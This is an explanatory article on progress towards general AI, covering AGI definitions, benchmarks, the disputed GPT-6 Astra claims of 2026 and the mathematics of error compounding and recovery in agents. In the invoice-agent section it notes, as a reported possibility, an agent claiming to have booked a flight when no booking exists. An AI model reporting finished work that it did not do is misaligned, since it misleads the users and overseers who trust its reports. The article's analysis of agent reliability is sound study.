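# Progress towards general AI and the competence of AI agents at multi-step work

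## Narrow AI, general AI and agents: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people do by thinking. People who forecast AI progress argue over two questions in particular. One is whether AI systems are moving from skill at particular tasks towards general intelligence, the breadth of ability that lets one person keep accounts, settle a quarrel and learn a new trade. The other is how well AI agents, which plan and use software tools over many steps, can complete a whole piece of work.

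### Breadth and level

Researchers use the term narrow AI for systems that engineers built around a single task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), if the task or its setting changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram a narrow system before it works as well as it did. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, could play nothing else. Its successor AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because it learned through millions of games against itself.

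Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and the same model can then translate a letter, write a program or summarise a contract, depending on what the user types. Predicting words is a specific task, like playing chess, but it leads to a much wider range of abilities. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that a system must learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of it.

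Judging whether a language model is "general" requires separating breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can handle, from level, which is how well it handles them compared with people. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind put the two measures into a grid, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces with an extra column. In the narrow column, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is in the row for systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are one row higher, above every human. The general column was empty in both rows.

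Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to dividing AI into only narrow and general. Their scale of breadth runs from a single speciality (AlphaGo) through a family of related tasks, such as board games, to several different domains, then most domains of human thought, then all of them. The top of such a scale is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the system must do them and how to test it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001.

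*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead measures narrowness by the human effort each new use requires, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. By this measure, today's large models are still mostly narrow, because people do so much of the work of adapting them. The disagreement is partly about words, but the measure does capture how much human preparation lies behind a success, which matters a great deal for agents.

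### How an agent works

A chatbot returns text and stops. An agent is a language model run in a loop. Surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, feeds the model's output and the results of that output back to it as new input until some condition ends the run. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* shows this loop in six lines of code.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a text prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, a short text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.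 A single request can take hundreds of these rounds.

The growing text is also the agent's working memory, since Codex sends the entire history again with every query. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The agent must then look up any missing information again or work without it.

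A run normally ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. The scaffold can also stop the run, for instance after a maximum number of rounds, as recommended in *Building effective agents* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The usual signal that the work is finished is therefore the model's own report, and nothing in the loop tests whether that report is true unless someone builds in a check.

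An agent's competence therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, then 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold.

### One disputed invoice

A workflow is a task made of steps that depend on one another, often across several programs or people, and it counts only when all of it is done. Some engineers, including Anthropic's, use the word only for systems whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop that she was invoiced for four chairs at $80 each but received only three. The shop's agent has tools to read mail, search orders, open the refund policy, make payments and update the accounts.

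1. It reads the message and works out the claim: one chair missing, money back wanted. It may take the complaint for a return, or miss a second complaint further down.
2. It finds the order and confirms who the customer is. If she has ordered chairs twice, it may open the wrong order.
3. It checks the policy, which allows refunds of up to $100 without a manager. It may read last year's version.
4. It issues the refund. It may enter $320 instead of $80, or pay twice because the payment system was slow to confirm the first attempt.
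5. It records the refund, corrects the invoice and writes to the customer. If it forgets the invoice, the shop will chase her for a chair she never had.

The loop handles these mistakes well when a tool reports them. A mistyped order number, for example, returns an error, which goes into the prompt so the agent can try again. But no tool reports the wrong order in step 2, because the search returns a valid record and every later step succeeds on it. This is one way that errors compound along a chain.

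The steps also differ in how serious the consequences of a mistake are. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses this difference to explain why agents that research and write reports have been more useful than agents that shop. A reader can throw away a bad report, but when a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, it has already spent the user's money.

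Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund has gone through and the ticket is closed, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity and stayed under a $100 limit. Anthropic advises testers to give partial credit to an agent that diagnoses the problem but fails to issue the refund, although that result is of no use to the customer.

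### Hard questions, long tasks and jobs

A school-leaver could do any one of the five steps in the invoice case. The difficulty is in getting them all right, in order, on live records. A hard question, by contrast, is stated in full at the start, its difficulty is all in the reasoning, and the answer is text that an examiner can mark. Excellent results on hard questions are therefore weaker evidence of the ability to complete workflows than they appear to be.

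Finishing a long task is a separate ability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A truly long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

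Even if an agent could finish day-long tasks, that would not amount to doing a job. METR notes that its tasks suit a newcomer or freelancer with little background, whereas an employee draws on months of context. The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their instructions are complete and a program can score the results, while most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can apply. Jobs also include work that nobody has specified. For example, a clerk who handles disputed invoices may notice that one warehouse keeps sending short orders and call the warehouse about it.

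### Benchmarks and their limits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent real bug reports from open-source software. The agent solves a task if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

That makes software repair a verifiable task, meaning that a machine can quickly check whether it succeeded. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because developers can let a system practise and have the checker score its attempts. This "law" is a rule of thumb, but it fits the early strength of agents in programming. The invoice case is only partly verifiable. A program can confirm that $80 left the account, but deciding whether the shop owed the customer $80 may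 take judgement.

Benchmarks wear out. On SWE-bench Verified the best scores went from 40% or less to above 80% in about a year, Anthropic notes, and as scores near the top a large improvement in a model shows up as a small rise. Saturation is the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things for it: the top scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to permit. When only the first holds, they speak of stagnation, since a new kind of model may yet pull ahead. They measure the crowding at the top with an index,

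S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best model divided by the standard error of that gap. On a test of 400 questions with a leader at 92%, a fifth model at 90% gives S ≈ 0.95, and a fifth model at 72% gives S ≈ 0.05. Of 60 text benchmarks they found 29 saturated, with older ones more often so. The exact count deserves some caution. To keep huge tests from dominating, the formula treats a test of *n* questions as though it had √*n*, which widens the error and makes models look harder to tell apart. With the full *n* the benchmarks keep nearly the same ranking, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of five saturation bands.

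An average score also hides jaggedness, the unevenness that puts a system far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Researchers coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe strengths and weaknesses that did not follow human intuitions of difficulty, according to One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness by how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The newer model was stronger and less jagged, but two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method.

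Jaggedness also appears within a single easy task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four close variants of a question correctly four times each, sixteen answers in all. People scored 90.8% on a single try at the original questions but were not given the sixteen-answer version, so the drop is evidence that the models are inconsistent but not much evidence about whether people are more consistent.

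### Why the two questions come apart

A shop could make its invoice agent very reliable by giving it five tools, one policy file and a spending limit, but this would bring the agent no closer to general intelligence. A system could also attempt any task and still need supervision on all of them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its weak spots are difficult to locate. Breadth does help an agent complete real workflows, because it lets the agent handle exceptions, such as a customer who attaches a photograph or writes in Portuguese. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that gaps in abilities such as monitoring one's own work both produce jaggedness and hold back the step from chatbot to full agent. This is plausible, but Burnell and colleagues, who also expect a system that plans badly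 to struggle with long tasks, say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

### Kinds of evidence

Definitions and theory settle what would count as general and can predict how errors ought to build up over many steps, but they don't show how a particular system behaves. To find that out, researchers mostly use controlled tests, which put many systems through the same tasks under the same conditions and which others can repeat. A test can still mislead if it differs from real use or if its scoring is too rigid. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a battery of cognitive tests, say that the battery cannot replace trying a system on the workflow it is meant for.

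Measurements on paid work come closer to real working conditions. Researchers give agents projects that clients once paid professionals to do, and judges decide whether the results would have been acceptable. The samples are small, grading is slow, and fixed briefs leave out clients who change their minds partway through. Records from organisations that use agents do include such changes, but the organisations choose which work to hand over and which figures to publish, and often nobody has established a right answer to score the agent against.

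Surveys of businesses cover far more firms and can show how quickly adoption spreads. They are poor evidence of competence, because a manager who reports using agents may mean a three-week trial or a system that handles every refund. Of these sources, only forecasts are directly about the future, but they record beliefs that cannot be checked until the forecast date arrives.

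## Definitions of general intelligence and how current systems score on them

People can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because definitions of AGI use different measures of success. One is based on the reward an agent collects across many environments, and another on how efficiently it learns. Others compare a system with skilled adults, the paid workforce, or the mental abilities of one educated person.

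### Environments, learning, rank and paid work

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. "Agent" has a broader meaning here than a language model in a loop, and covers anything that acts and then receives observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

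where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

The formula can rank agents, but it doesn't set a minimum score for general intelligence. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a more practical related test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts across automatically generated environments.

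In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it was to generalise from that practice. If two programs reach the same standard at a card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet based the ARC-AGI tests on this idea.

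Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) places AI systems on a grid of breadth and performance level instead of classing each one as AGI or not. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level of general intelligence, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do far better on some of them. It does not need a body. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 as "emerging AGI". The definition's weak point is that there is no agreed list of what counts as "most cognitive tasks".

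In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney points out that wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward all affect which work is valuable. A system could therefore start or stop counting as AGI without any change in its abilities. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans or at what tasks.

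OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, reportedly used a stricter financial test, treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note this test in *A Definition of AGI* and object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. Profit measures demand for a product, which can be high even if the product is narrow.

### A battery modelled on human abilities

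Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its abilities. Their proposal stands out because it turns this definition into a list of scored tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. Psychologists built the theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general ability at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. Most major clinical intelligence tests follow this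 scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and gave each 10% of the total score, so 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
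| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
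| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI's models gained 30 points between 2023 and 2025, 19 of them in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither the 2023 model nor the 2025 model scored any points for long-term memory storage. This domain covers learning something new and using it later, such as the ending of a draft novel that a user shared the day before, or a new balance sheet format that colleagues discussed that week. A clerk uses the same ability to notice that one warehouse keeps sending short orders. A model without it must learn its context again in every conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

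Engineers work around the gap by adding text to the prompt or giving the model a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. Long prompts are expensive to run, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also consider fetching facts from a database a poor substitute for learning through experience. The distinction may not matter much to an employer if the notes supplied to the model are good enough, but it matters for judging whether the model itself can learn.

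The total scores are less reliable than they look. The tasks are marked by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different scores. The sample tasks are in English, and the list of abilities leaves out physical skill. Equal weighting is one of many possible choices. The scores also do not directly predict automation, because the tests leave out specialised know-how for particular jobs.

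Nobody appears to have published scores for any 2026 model. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and it would be a mistake to apply it to GPT-6.

### What an average hides

An arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has a mean of 90%, even if the 0% means it can't remember anything. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every domain, because the domains depend on one another. For instance, a person with very poor working memory will also reason badly about complicated things.

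Fourati's alternative uses generalised means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score in the set. To avoid picking one exponent, Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1.

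In the nine-and-one example, the geometric mean is 0, because any product that contains a zero is zero. Real models' scores also fall sharply. In Fourati's data, GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the published total, but scores only 24% on the new measure. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

These numbers, however, depend on how zeros are handled. Since a single zero would reduce much of the scale to zero, Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. The geometric mean in the example is then the tenth root of 0.000001, or about 25%. If he had used one in a thousand, it would have been about 50%. No test of long-term memory can distinguish a score of one in a million from one in a thousand, so the choice between them is arbitrary, yet it has a large effect on the systems the measure is meant for.

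Fourati also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is three points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. He takes this as a sign of how much one bottleneck can hold a system back, but geometric means also rise sharply whenever a score near zero increases. He adds that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an ideal mind are on different scales.

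Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory would be functionally impaired, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. This is a better remedy than a new formula because a zero beside "long-term memory storage" shows readers what is wrong, whereas a total of 24% could come from one missing faculty or from ten mediocre ones. The dispute does not affect the definition of general intelligence, since a system reaches 100% on either measure only when every domain is at 100%. The choice of average changes only how far below 100% other systems score.

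### Human tests on machines

Other critics object to using human psychometrics on machines at all. Psychologists identified the broad abilities from how scores vary among people. A short recall test is informative about a person because people who do well on it tend to do well on many tasks it doesn't cover. This link may not hold for a language model, which is trained on far more text than any person could read, possibly including the test questions. A high score may therefore reveal little about its other abilities. A machine's abilities may not even divide into the same ten groups.

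The speed domain can be an awkward fit for AI models. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10, the same as GPT-4. Both can read, write and do simple sums quickly, but they lost marks on reaction times and moving a mouse. Faster hardware could raise such marks without making a model more intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to begin. They advise graders to rephrase questions to catch memorised answers. They also cite research in which many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used to train them, which is some reason to think that machine abilities also rise together. The defence is more convincing for low marks than for high ones. A system that cannot recall what its user told it yesterday has a real gap, whatever theory the test is based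 on. But a perfect mark for planning a 14-day holiday is weak evidence that the system could plan a factory move.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission, the Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In another interview, he said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing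 term".

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". He had announced it twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that standard in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until an agent, or one person with a model, builds such a business.

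Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Both Huang and Brockman plainly do, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but does not make them wrong. Evidence was hard to find, and the AGI Society, which runs an AGI research conference and journal, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, while stressing that none of them is generally accepted.

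Several tests on the list require things that a benchmark score cannot show. In Turing's imitation game, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot account for. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed abilities.

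The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. It scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said it was not claiming AGI, and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test covers adaptability and leaves out much of intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of prompts. That description doesn't quite fit ARC-AGI-3, since the better scaffold mainly supplies memory. Anyone scoring the two set-ups with the ten-domain battery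 would have to decide whether to count that memory as part of the model.

It is also not always clear which system the evidence is about. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society sensibly concludes that abilities spread across several systems are not all Astra's.

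The critics' replies vary in strength. Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That is plausible given how uneven earlier models' abilities were, but he did not name an example. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his music playlists from one service to another only after he sat "babysitting it for three hours". This was a single case involving an older model. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it against, but that reasoning would equally undermine a confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

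Halperin also proposed looking at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Because they reflect what investors expect from the economy, they are much more relevant to OpenAI's definition than to one about mental abilities. A machine could match an educated adult for years before growth statistics changed.

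### The ten-task bet

Marcus prefers a test that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes their bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks fall into three levels.

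- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
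- The most accomplished people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but they cannot divide the work among ten unrelated systems. The suggested budget is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges makes the decision and has wide discretion.

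On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the bet's ten tasks. He is a party to the bet and had not had early access to the model. AI looks close to succeeding on some of the tasks. Astra's success in unfamiliar game environments is relevant to the video-game task, though commercial games are much larger. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the discovery task. Astra's formal version of that proof is relevant to the proof task, which requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. No panel has ruled on any of these results.

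The bigger problem is that a score below eight would leave the question of general intelligence open, because the test requires extremely high ability as well as breadth. A system that passed all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the hardest four. Most well-educated adults would fail that test badly, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester rightly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also criticises Marcus for turning to them after helping to write the definition based on an educated adult. Eight passes would nevertheless be impressive evidence of generality.

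### Which definitions current systems meet

Current systems meet the definitions that require breadth but only a low level of performance. They have been at least "emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale since 2023. Agüera y Arcas goes further, telling Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", which would be years before Brockman and Huang said it arrived. Huxiu argues that the dispute would have ended if AGI had really arrived, but people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing whatever the machines do.

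Current systems get mixed results under Chollet's definition. Astra learns efficiently in new environments, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But the definition also counts everything a system absorbed before the test. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn from much less reading than people do. By that measure, today's models are very inefficient, even if they adapt quickly once trained.

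Current systems probably do not yet meet OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. In OpenAI's published results on tests of agents, Astra scored 72.6% for operating a computer and 41.4% for office automation, which seems inconsistent with that standard. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The charter also makes no exception for physical work, which a language model cannot do without a robot. The billion-dollar company that Huang described does not exist yet either.

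There are no results for the remaining definitions. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score, and nobody has measured a model against the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, so "competent AGI" could already exist without anyone having confirmed it. GPT-5 clearly fell short of the educated adult, but it is unknown whether Astra does. That gap would be the easiest to close because the tasks are public and anyone can mark them by hand. The most informative part would be the memory tests, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

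## Why long chains of steps fail: the mathematics of reliability

An agent can have every ability that a workflow requires and still rarely finish it, because small error rates multiply. If the shop's refund agent gets each of its five steps right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. In general, if *n* steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability

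pⁿ.

A hundred-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time when each step has a 99.9% chance of success, about 37% of the time at 99%, and 0.6% of the time at 95%.

The formula has an optimistic side too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find the longest chain that a system can complete with a given success rate *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the task the system can complete at even odds ten times longer.

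### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then at Meta and New York University, applied the same mathematics to language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". When he presented the argument again in September 2025, his slides included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade site PPC Land.

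The algebra is correct under three premises, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. If *e* is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. If it is 0.1%, the chance halves about every 700. A model with either rate could not be relied on for a correct answer several pages long.

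In LeCun's formula, *e* covers only the errors that the model never repairs. A model that writes a wrong line of algebra, notices the mistake and corrects it has not left the set of correct answers. The number of slips in a model's text is therefore a poor guide to *e*, and LeCun's slide gives no value for it. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with one in which a system moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of recovering at every step, but reports no results.

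### Catching and repairing errors

Agents have more opportunities for repair than LeCun's formula allows, because their tools return results. Suppose an agent notices a failed step with probability *c* and tries again with the same chance of success. The step's eventual chance of success, *q*, is then the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, noticing and starting over: q = p + (1 − p)·c·q. Solving for *q* gives

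q = p / (1 − (1 − p)c).

If each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and 90% of failures are caught and retried (c = 0.9), each step eventually succeeds 99.5% of the time. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 59% of the time, compared with 0.6% without retries, and needs only about five extra attempts.

| Success per attempt (p) | No failures noticed | Half noticed | 90% noticed | 99% noticed |
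|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 7% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The table gives the chance of completing a hundred steps. Noticing 90% of failures helps about as much as making a tenth as many, because the error rate that remains is roughly (1 − p)(1 − c) per step, where p is the chance that a step succeeds and c is the chance that a failure is noticed.

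This works only if the agent can safely repeat the step. Paying a refund twice, for example, is a second error. The check must also never reject good work. A high *c* is probably the hardest condition to meet. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Some mistakes, such as opening the wrong order in the invoice case, produce no error message. If an agent had perfect checks on 95 of 100 steps and got each of the five unchecked steps right 95% of the time, it would complete the whole task correctly only 77% of the time.

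*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors in practice. Two AI models marked the errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and three researchers checked every mark. On desktop tasks, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors, typically within two steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. On web tasks, agents repaired 32.8%, but those runs used a different model and scaffold, so the lower rate may not be due to the tasks. In a hypothetical hundred-step chain with 95% success per attempt, repairing 54.8% of errors would raise the chance of finishing to about 10%, and repairing 65.9% would raise it to about 18%. The models tested are much less capable than the best of December 2026, which may recover more often.

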